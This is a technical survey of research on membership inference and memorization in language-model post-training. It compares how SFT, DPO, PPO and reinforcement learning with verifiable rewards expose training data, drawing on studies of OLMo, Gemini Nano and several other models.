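Scores hardly changed up to 200,000 examples and then fell sharply, and the entropy attack went from the best of the three to little better than guessing. If each example's influence simply shrank in proportion to the growth of the dataset, the decline should have been steadier. Whatever the cause, small fine-tuning experiments, which are common in this literature, can greatly overstate how well the same attacks would work on a large post-training run.

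Dataset size matters here because developers add safety data in different ways. Olmo 3's safety prompts are a small part of a very large SFT mix. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on 10,000 refusals has a dataset closer in size to those at the top of the table, where attacks work best. None of the examples tested were refusals, so this is an inference from dataset size alone.

### What a reference model recovers

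Low scores on a large dataset could also mean that the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested this by subtracting a reference model's score from the target's, using the checkpoint from before the stage in question. They describe the improvement as limited. That is fair for the average across all three stages, where Min-K% rose from 0.532 to 0.604, but the average combines a large gain with almost none:

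| Data and target model | Min-K% alone | Min-K% with reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples, after SFT | 0.594 | 0.796 |
| DPO pairs, after DPO | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts, after RL | 0.499 | 0.496 |

In the first row, which is for the full-size model trained on 2.15 million examples, the large dataset had hidden much of the SFT signal from the simple attack without removing it. With so many examples, training on any one of them has a small effect compared with the ordinary differences in how predictable texts are. Comparing against the reference model cancels those differences. Anyone can use the reference-model attack when a developer publishes the base model alongside the chat model.

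The attacker does not need the true base model. On a model trained with a million SFT examples, the loss attack scored 0.62 alone and 0.70 with the true base model as reference. With a smaller chat model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, as the reference instead, it scored 0.74. Keeping the base model secret would therefore do little to protect SFT data.

### Finished models with matched non-members

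For OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues used the finished OLMo 2 Instruct models rather than training their own. This made fair non-members harder to find, because nobody had set examples aside in advance. They used a multi-step procedure to build the matched groups mentioned earlier.

Candidate non-members had to come from the same source as the training data, either from an official test split or from the part of a collection that OLMo 2's developers had not used. Where the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold, the unused text had lower quality scores. For those sources, Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. For web pages, the average quality scores of the two groups were 0.01809 and 0.01811.

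They then discarded any candidate that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the model's complete training data, from pre-training through reinforcement learning. An earlier benchmark by Duan and colleagues had allowed up to 80% overlap. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of about 5%. Finally, they used a search algorithm, with up to ten million swaps, to find a set of members that matched the non-members in number, total length, word frequencies and, where available, dates.

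No arXiv candidates passed the strict filter, and Wikipedia had no suitable source of non-members, so OLMo-Detect cannot repeat the earlier comparison on the type of text that MIA-Tuner used.

The table shows selected results for data from the three post-training stages. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem.

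| Data | Attack | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | Loss | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| SFT examples | Min-K%++ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DPO pairs | Loss | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| DPO pairs | Lowercase | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| RLVR problems | Loss | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| RLVR problems | Min-K%++ | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

On SFT and DPO data, this broadly agrees with WildTrace. Min-K%++ was again the best attack on SFT examples, despite its near-chance scores on pre-training data. It did especially well on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, averaging 0.78 across the four sizes. Although WildChat's creators removed names and contact details before release, it is the closest match in these tests to the private conversations that might go into a company's alignment data.

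On the DPO pairs, the attacks averaged 0.50. The loss attack scored below 0.5 at every size, so the non-members looked slightly more like training data than the members did. This is possibly because Shi and colleagues had to generate the non-members' responses themselves by rerunning the developers' pipeline, and small differences in the responses could affect the loss. The scores are also imprecise because each group had only about 110 pairs.

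Larger models did not consistently leak more SFT data. The 1B and 32B models were trained on a slightly different SFT mix from the 7B and 13B models, which makes the sizes hard to compare. The RLVR problems, however, became easier to detect between 1B and 13B.

### The high scores on reinforcement-learning data

The RLVR scores are probably not strong evidence that reinforcement learning exposes its training data, because the attack may be detecting exposure from an earlier stage. About half of the test problems come from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. OLMo 2's developers had already included GSM8K's training problems in mid-training, where the model learned to predict the text of the problems and solutions directly. The rest come from MATH, a competition-level dataset, and were less detectable, averaging 0.82 on the loss attack against 0.96 for GSM8K. Mid-training is a less obvious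 explanation for the MATH scores.

Other evidence supports this. WildTrace found no membership signal in its reinforcement-learning prompts. In a controlled experiment, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026, *From Representation to Readout*) found that reinforcement learning on a problem had almost no effect on its loss. They added 64 math problems to a pool of 640 reinforcement-learning prompts and held out another 64. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. For comparison, they trained the same model, Qwen2-7B, on the worked solutions with SFT, matching the number of times it saw each problem.

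| Qwen2-7B, loss attack on worked solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| After one pass of SFT | 0.661 |
| After two passes of SFT | 0.908 |
| After one pass of RLVR | 0.493 |
| After two passes of RLVR | 0.494 |

RLVR raised the loss on members' worked solutions by 0.56 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), but the loss rose by almost the same amount for non-members, so the change does not help an attacker tell the two groups apart. In alignment studies generally, a large change in a model's probabilities does not necessarily mean that the membership signal has changed.

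Membership did show up faintly in the model's accuracy. Before training, the model solved 14.1% of members and 13.2% of non-members. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. The final gap of 8.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9, and more than half of the widening came from worse results on non-members, so the effect needs repeating on a larger set. If it holds up, an attacker who can only send prompts and read replies might detect a membership signal that an attacker reading the loss would miss.

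GSM8K also gave a very different result on another model family. Zhang and colleagues tested Apertus, an open family whose post-training data includes the GSM8K training problems, and six attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the larger OLMo 2 models, the best attacks scored close to 1. The type of data, which Shi and colleagues hold responsible, therefore can't be the whole explanation. When and how often a model trains on the text must matter too, although Shi and colleagues found that repetition alone did not explain the differences between their datasets.

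### Signals that do not reach the output

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. A final component, the output head, converts the last representation into probabilities for the next token. The attacks above use only those probabilities, but a middle layer can contain information that doesn't affect them.

Dai and colleagues measure this with two scores for each layer $\ell$. For the first, they train a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict the correct next token from that layer's representation. For the second, they skip the remaining layers and apply the model's own output head directly. In each case they calculate how much lower the average loss is than it would be for a guess based only on how common each token is:

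$$D(\ell)=\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}-\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}(\ell),\qquad U(\ell)=\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}-\mathcal L_{\text{head}}(\ell)$$

Suppose guessing from frequency gives a loss of 5, the probe gives 3 and the output head gives 4.5. Then $D$ is 2 and $U$ is 0.5. The layer contains much more information about the next token than the output head can use.

Neither score measures membership by itself, so Dai and colleagues compare how training changes it for the two groups:

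$$\text{effect on } X=(\text{change in } X \text{ for members})-(\text{change in } X \text{ for non-members})$$

where $X$ is either $D$ or $U$. In these terms, a masked membership signal would be a difference that remains in $D$ after it has disappeared from $U$. An erased signal would be absent from both, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Supervised fine-tuning of Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition math problems produced a difference between members and non-members in both scores, and the difference grew with more passes over the training data. An attack called ADRA+ then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reconstruct the candidate texts. This lowered $U$ for both groups, but less for members, which opened a gap at the last layer of 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 nats on the other. There was no comparable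 gap in $D$.

So further training can change how visibly a model's output separates members from non-members while leaving the measured information in its layers much the same. That makes masking plausible, but the extra training in this experiment did the opposite and made the difference more visible. ADRA+ is also an attack, not a form of alignment, and each run included only 16 or 32 members.

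The closest evidence for a membership signal that exists inside a model but not in its output comes from pre-training data. Dai and colleagues trained probes to predict membership on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, and the best layer of Qwen2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.78. For Min-K%++ on the same benchmark, they cite a score of 0.506 from the paper that introduced ADRA+. However, the benchmark's members and non-members again come from different periods. The probe beat a classifier that saw only the text, but a model's internal representation of a text may capture its date much better than word counts do.

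Probing the model's internals helped less on SFT data. The same kind of probe on Tulu 3, whose SFT mix OLMo 2's developers adapted, reached at most 0.605 on WildChat and 0.553 on Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. Min-K%++, which uses only output probabilities, averaged 0.78 and 0.66 on these sources in OLMo 2. The models and test sets differ, so these results don't prove that the probes missed anything, but they give no reason to expect a large signal that output probabilities don't reveal.

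### Erased, masked or diluted

For SFT data, the evidence fits dilution best. More examples in the same stage made each one much harder to detect, and a reference model recovered a good part of the signal. In the one experiment that tracked the signal through DPO and reinforcement learning, neither erased it, and the attack's score fell so little that there was hardly any drop for masking to explain.

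None of these studies followed pre-training data through alignment. WildTrace tracked only SFT examples, and OLMo-Detect has scores for pre-training data only from after alignment. Dai and colleagues did test SFT on a model with pre-training members, but they trained on the same texts they were testing, which strengthens the signal and does not show how unrelated tuning would affect it. SFT is the step most likely to disturb traces of pre-training data, because it uses a large dataset and a much higher learning rate, but nobody has examined it in this way. OLMo-Detect's non-members would suit that test, since they have little overlap with the data from any stage, and the test would only require running the same attacks on the OLMo 2 base models.

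None of the three studies isolates safety examples, either. Dai and colleagues used mathematics in their controlled experiments. OLMo 2's SFT mix for the 7B and 13B models contains 110,983 safety prompts, about 12% of the total, but the developers had used all of the three source datasets, so Shi and colleagues had no non-members to compare them with. WildTrace could have avoided that problem because Zhang and colleagues trained on the Olmo 3 mix, including its safety prompts. Holding out 250 of those prompts as a fifth task would have required almost nothing extra.

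## Reinforcement learning from human feedback in a code-completion model

None of those three studies tested data that reaches a model only through a reward model, which is how human preferences enter RLHF. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) put the same examples into different stages of the pipeline and checked whether the finished model could reproduce them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google, call the work a first step. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that there was still little other research on how memorization passes through reinforcement learning.

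Pappu and colleagues mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, which they trained to fill in missing code as a programmer's editor does. The data at risk is the developer's own alignment data. The tester already has the example being tested, gives the model the surrounding code, and sees only its output. This tests memorization, and they did not run a membership-inference attack.

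### Counting only what the model could not have guessed

Code is repetitive, so a correct completion proves little. Any competent model will close the bracket in `range(10`, whether or not it trained on that line. Pappu and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual definition. They split a training example $x$ into a prompt $x_p$ and a target $x_t$, and compare a model $f_1$ that trained on the example with a control model $f_2$ that did not. The example counts as memorized if

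$$d\big(f_1(x_p),x_t\big)\le 0.1\quad\text{and}\quad d\big(f_2(x_p),x_t\big)>0.1$$

$d$ is the normalized edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. With a 40-character target, the first model may get up to four characters wrong, and the control must get at least five wrong. Both models always pick the most probable next token.

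A strict test needs a separate control model for each example, trained on all the other data. Training that many models would take far too much compute, so Pappu and colleagues used one control model, trained on public code and on none of the test examples. They also dropped targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that a model could mostly copy from the prompt.

The test examples were 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks, which a larger model, Gemini Ultra, wrote using a library that does not exist. In 2,992 of them, a line opens a file. Pappu and colleagues gave 1,489 of these an invented file path that looks personal, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, and labeled them as good completions. They used only 100 invented paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. The other 1,503 programs kept their ordinary paths and were labeled bad. A reward model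 trained on these labels should learn to reward private-looking paths, making those paths more likely than usual to leak. For the roughly 3,500 remaining programs, the target was a random line of code, always labeled good.

### What survives reinforcement learning

The first experiment used the programs only for SFT. After 18 passes, the model had memorized 319 of the ordinary programs, about 9%. Pappu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with other prompts and a reward model that had not been trained on the programs. Between 43% and 47% of the 319 stayed memorized, although they write in their abstract that memorized examples remain so "in the majority of cases".

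The private-looking paths fit the abstract better, as long as the KL penalty was not too weak. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for the completion $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' predictions differ. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the price of moving away. If training ran all the way to the optimum, the result would be

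$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}$$

A memorized completion is one that $\pi_0$ already makes very probable. Suppose it has a probability of 90%, and a rival completion with a probability of 5% scores 0.3 higher. The initial odds are 18 to 1 in favor of the memorized text. With the penalty coefficient $\alpha$ at 0.5, optimal training reduces those odds only to about 10 to 1. At 0.1, the two completions become about equally likely, and at 0.005 the model almost always produces the rival. These scores are invented and real runs stop short of the optimum, but the example shows why a strong penalty preserves old memorization.

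The measured rates follow the same pattern. The last column is the model's score on a standard test of filling in single lines of code.

| KL coefficient | Private-looking paths reproduced | Single-line completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.507 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 |
| 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 |

With the weakest penalty, the rate at which the model recited the paths dropped to 12.6%, but the model also lost more than half of its skill at completing code (last column). A developer would not ship a model that had lost so much skill, and the drop may not be purely a privacy gain, since the model may have stopped reciting the paths partly because it had become bad at completing anything.

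The survival rate of the ordinary programs, by contrast, hardly depended on $\alpha$, and more than half were lost even at 0.5, where the model's skill was intact. Repetition may explain the difference. With 15 programs per path and 18 passes, the model trained on each path about 270 times, compared with 18 times for an ordinary line. When a line is weakly memorized, one changed token near the start can make the rest of the completion diverge. If this explanation is right, many of the lost lines probably left a trace that a probability-based test could still find, as Min-K%++ did for the SFT examples in WildTrace.

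### The reward model as a narrow channel

The second experiment tested whether the programs could leak through the reward model. Pappu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the control model, to rule out SFT as the source of any leak, and used a reward model trained on the programs. The reward model scored good paths clearly above bad ones, so it had learned its data. Reinforcement learning used the prompts from the programs but never the targets.

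They also tried identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model.

| How the programs reached the model | Ordinary programs memorized | Private-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct SFT, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
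| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

(The SFT model in the table is not the one that memorized 319 programs. It trained on different public code alongside them.)

The low rates in the second row make sense because a reward carries little information. SFT specifies the right token at every position, so a 20-token path with an average loss of 3 nats per token supplies about 87 bits. A reward is one number for a whole completion. Even if training could distinguish 256 reward levels, each reward would supply at most 8 bits, and those bits would concern a completion the model wrote itself. The model could learn Megan Collins's file path from the reward only if it first wrote something close to that path by chance.

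Reinforcement learning collects many rewards, though, so in principle the model could gradually learn to produce a string that the reward model scores highly. Pappu and colleagues tested this by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.005. The model then answered every prompt with a single hash sign, which opens a comment in Python. The ordinary programs all had good labels, and 40–50% of their lines were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to score any comment highly. Pappu and colleagues repeated the run with a reward model trained only on the path data and still found no clear case of memorization.

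A developer who publishes the reward model, or lets outsiders query its scores, gives up much of the protection of the narrow channel. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two public preference datasets, then compared, for each pair, the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Most pairs were easier for the models trained on them, especially when the rater had strongly favored one response. The reward models also picked up on which chatbot had written a response and, in one dataset, on a group of raters who came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues did not run a membership attack, but such an attack relies on a gap between seen and unseen pairs like the one they found.

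Pappu and colleagues recommend RLHF over direct preference learning for sensitive data, based on the IPO figures. The result for ordinary programs supports this recommendation and, as one would expect, a method that trains on the words of each example fits them closely. But they ran IPO on a different model family, with a different control model, so the twentyfold gap is only a rough measure of the method's effect. The private-looking paths, which stand in for the data most in need of protection, barely leaked under either method.

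Only one of the tests by Pappu and colleagues used safety data. The data came from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. This test used larger models, with Gemini Nano-1 as the reward model and Gemini Pro as the model being aligned. Pappu and colleagues again found very little memorization, though they show this in a plot and give no percentage. The test was also easier to pass than the one on code, because the prompts for reinforcement learning came from another dataset, so the model never trained on the openings of the conversations it might have reproduced. The result also does not isolate safety training, since the dataset mixes helpfulness with harmlessness.

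### Prompts in reinforcement learning

The model receives prompts directly during RLHF, although the objective scores only the completions. To test whether it memorizes prompts, Pappu and colleagues used the programs only as reinforcement-learning prompts. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 passes with $\alpha$ at 0.005, the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. The rate for Gemini Pro was slightly higher but below 1%.

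A stronger KL penalty (a higher $\alpha$) reduced memorization of the reinforcement-learning prompts because it limited how closely the model could fit them. It also preserves whatever the model memorized in SFT, so a developer worried about both datasets has to address memorization of the SFT data before reinforcement learning begins.

Later work suggests that these rates may be too low. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn. One output had the same problem, working and answer as a multiple-choice arithmetic question in the SFT data, but different wrong options. The string similarity was 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 (equivalent to Pappu and colleagues' edit distance of 0.1), while a similarity score based on meaning was 0.99. They estimate that string matching missed at least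 90% of what an attacker could extract.

How much this matters depends on the data. A rival company can still use a math problem with its numbers changed, but a file path with the name changed no longer identifies anyone. The meaning-based score was also not compared with a control model, so a model not trained on the example might have written something similar.

Barbero and colleagues also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, outputs some of its reinforcement-learning prompts word for word. For some prompts, the probability of generating them rose from about $10^{-11}$ in the base model to $10^{-5}$ after training. They call this surprising and don't explain the mechanism. Their comparison covers only prompts from the training set, so the rise could reflect a general shift toward writing math questions of that kind. Measuring the change in probability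 for held-out prompts as well would settle whether it does.

### Recitation and membership

An attacker can tell that a model trained on an example even if the model almost never recites it. Suppose reinforcement learning had raised the probability of one of the invented paths from one in a billion to one in a million. The model would still never print the path when choosing the most probable token each time, so the example would count as not memorized. But an attacker with token probabilities and the earlier checkpoint would see a thousandfold increase, which would reveal membership if the probabilities of paths outside the training data had not changed. In Hayes and colleagues' results, LiRA identified hundreds of members that nobody could practically extract.

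The 0.9% and 0% figures are good evidence against easy recitation but little evidence about membership. Pappu and colleagues could have measured membership with the models they had by holding back some of the synthetic programs and comparing each target's probability under the aligned model and the control.

Reinforcement learning can also be effective at storing text that the model wrote itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded only the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. After being rewarded for reasoning that contained a falsehood, the models chose that falsehood 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set,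 the change was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning made almost no difference.

This suggests that private details could bypass the narrow channel in a way Pappu and colleagues did not test. If a user's prompt contains such details and a rewarded reply repeats them, training reinforces text that includes them.

### Detecting prompts when there is no target text

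Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses prompts and a program that checks the answers, with no reward model or human preferences. Dai and colleagues found that loss-based attacks detect nothing there, although 59 of their 64 member problems had contributed to at least one update. In their account, whether these attacks work depends on how much the member's own text determines the training signal. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of membership in the model's behavior instead.

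Their scenario is an audit in which someone owns a private set of problems and suspects that a company trained on them. The auditor has the released weights, the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and a way to check answers. In the main experiments, the auditor also has labeled members and non-members from the same source, so the results are an upper bound.

The approach follows from how training works. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training weights answer $i$ by its advantage:

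$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. Training should therefore leave a trace of a prompt when the model could solve it only some of the time.

Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt from the model before and after training and record how often each version is right. They also measure how far training shifted the token probabilities on the trained model's own answers. A small classifier combines these measurements into one score. Accuracy contributes most to ranking members above non-members, but it identifies almost no members at a very low false-positive rate, where the shift in probabilities is more useful.

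The experiments used 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on competition math. They used both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. The "older attacks" column gives the best result from 13 versions of existing methods, such as loss and Min-K%.

| Model | AUROC, older attacks | AUROC, Liu and colleagues | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUROC, prompts already mastered | AUROC, prompts actively learned |
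|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.588 | 0.713 | 7.3% | 0.551 | 0.765 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.606 | 0.835 | 15.4% | 0.518 | 0.912 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.598 | 0.749 | 8.4% | 0.525 | 0.877 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.645 | 0.819 | 10.7% | 0.485 | 0.937 |

The last two columns support the reasoning about advantages. The audit performed close to chance on prompts that both models solved every time, but it worked well on prompts with a mix of successes and failures.

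The TPR figures are less reliable than the AUROCs. The test sets held about 508 prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% amounts to less than one non-member, and the threshold allows no false positives. A single unusual non-member can therefore change the TPR a lot. Training also ran for 60 passes, which makes members easier to tell apart from non-members. But Liu and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.7 on instruction-following and tool-use data after only two passes, so heavy repetition isn't essential.

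The audit in effect measures how much more the model improved on its training prompts than on similar ones. Liu and colleagues achieved nearly perfect detection when they used data on which the model generalized poorly. Most false alarms were easy prompts on which the model had improved without training on them. A classifier built for GRPO worked poorly on DAPO, and vice versa, which is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know the company's training method.

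A stronger KL penalty did little to prevent membership inference on the 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.729, while accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. On the smaller model, the stronger penalty reduced the TPR from 7.3% to 0.6% but also removed most of the benefit of training. The penalty that kept recitation of prompts low in the code-completion model is therefore a weak defense against this kind of membership test.

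The audit gave mixed results when it had access only to the model's text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes this more limited access and looks for policy collapse, in which the model's answers to its training prompts become less varied.

Liu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers and exclude alignment to subjective preferences. Safety training may fall between the two, because a classifier can judge whether a reply is a refusal, and an auditor could build a similar classifier. If the same reasoning applies, a harmful request that the model always refused before reinforcement learning would leave little trace. The exposed prompts would be those the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused.

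## Direct preference optimization compared with PPO

Pappu and colleagues compared IPO with reinforcement learning, but they used two different model families and looked only for recitation. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (*Exposing Privacy Gaps*, 2025) aligned the same base models with DPO and with PPO, then ran a membership-inference attack called PREMIA on the preference pairs. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.93 on pairs used for DPO and stayed close to 0.5 after PPO.

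The attacker in this test has a lot of information: a complete candidate pair, which response people preferred, and the probabilities that both the target and a reference model assign to each response.

### Where a preference pair enters each objective

Both methods assume that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends on the difference between two reward scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,

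$$P(y_w\text{ preferred}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

RLHF fits this formula with a separate reward model $r_\phi$. Each pair adds one term to that model's loss:

$$\ell_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

PPO then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

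$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the objective from the previous section, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The model writes the response $y$ during training. Neither $y_w$ nor $y_l$ appears in the formula, so they can affect the language model only by changing the reward model's scores.

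DPO starts from the known optimum of the same objective, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to that prompt. Let $\rho_y$ stand for the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model:

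$$\rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting the implied rewards into the reward model's loss then gives the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_{y_w}}{\rho_{y_l}}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model's loss includes both responses word for word. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, in proportion to the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. Pairs that the model can't predict from general patterns therefore get the strongest push, and fitting them probably requires memorizing something about them.

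*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these methods, draws the same distinction. DPO trains only on the preference pairs it is given and can generalize poorly when they cover few cases, whereas RLHF also trains on new responses that the model generates during training.

### PREMIA's scores

For a single response, PREMIA's score is the same ratio $\rho_y$ that appears in the DPO loss, which measures how much more probable alignment has made the response. The attacker guesses that a chosen response is a member if the ratio is high, and that a rejected response is a member if the ratio is low. For a whole pair, the score is the difference between the two ratios:

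$$\Delta\rho=\rho_{y_w}-\rho_{y_l}$$

Suppose the aligned model assigns the chosen response 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response 0.6 times. The pair's score is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. A pair whose probabilities didn't change during alignment scores 1 − 1 = 0. At the $\beta$ of 0.4 that Feng and colleagues used, the DPO loss on the example pair is 0.53, down from 0.69 at the start of training, so DPO almost directly optimizes the quantity that the attack measures.

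A positive score does not by itself show membership, because a model that has learned what people generally prefer will also favor the chosen response in pairs it never trained on. The attack works only to the extent that members score higher than similar non-members.

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two ratios, while PREMIA uses their difference, so the two do not match exactly. Suppose training cut the chosen response to half its original probability and the rejected one to a twentieth. By the DPO loss, this would be a better fit than the first example (a loss of 0.34), yet $\Delta\rho$ would fall to 0.45. An attack that compared the logarithms of the ratios would follow the loss more closely and might detect more.

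An attacker may also want to learn which response someone preferred. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that this is often the only sensitive part of a pair, since the prompt is frequently public and a model wrote the responses. A rater's choice between two answers to a political question, for example, may reveal the rater's views. Anyone who knew a pair was in the training data could guess the choice from the sign of $\Delta\rho$. PREMIA assumes the attacker already knows the choice, so its AUROCs don't measure this risk.

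### Stack Exchange answers and movie reviews

Feng and colleagues used preference pairs from Stack Exchange and IMDB. Each Stack Exchange pair holds two answers to the same question, and the chosen answer has more votes. The IMDB pairs hold texts about movies, and the chosen text is more positive. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. All the training used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

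The Stack Exchange experiments began with SFT on the chosen answers from 80,000 pairs, followed by either PPO or DPO using the same data. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns use the SFT model as the reference model.

| Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange | Base | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, chosen responses | – | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, rejected responses | – | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
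| AUROC, whole pairs | – | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Average reward (higher is better) | −1.92 | −1.95 | −0.77 | −1.04 |

The same pattern held for the other six models with reported whole-pair scores. The AUROC on Stack Exchange pairs was between 0.90 and 0.93 after DPO and between 0.51 and 0.54 after PPO. Older attacks that test one response at a time were far less effective. The best of them scored 0.60 on the chosen responses of the Mistral DPO model, where PREMIA scored 0.80.

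The PPO model also scored higher on reward, so by this measure the DPO model's greater exposure to membership inference brought no benefit. But the measure favors PPO because PPO, unlike DPO, trains the model to raise a reward model's score. The two models were about equal on measures of similarity to human-written answers.

Feng and colleagues report no true-positive rates, so it is hard to judge how much harm an AUC of 0.93 implies. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker could identify about 41% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of the candidate pairs were members, about 29% of the flagged pairs would be members. The tails of the actual score distributions could differ from this assumption, and the attacker could do much better or worse.

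On IMDB, the larger models hardly leaked at all:

| AUROC, whole pairs | Stack Exchange, DPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.934 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

Feng and colleagues explain the contrast by the difficulty of the task. Recognizing a positive review is easy, and Mistral-7B could distinguish chosen from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy after training on the first fifth of the data. It then had little left to learn from any particular pair, and it treated unseen pairs much like the ones it had trained on. Votes on technical answers are harder to predict from the text, because an answer can get more votes just because it was posted first. A model that keeps training on such pairs can lower its loss only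 by learning them individually.

This account fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, detection was nearly perfect on data that the model generalized from poorly. It also explains why larger GPT-2 models leaked less on IMDB and slightly more on Stack Exchange. But the datasets differ in size and text type as well as difficulty. A cleaner test would flip the labels of a random share of the IMDB pairs, making those pairs impossible to predict without changing anything else. If the account is right, the flipped pairs should be the easiest to detect.

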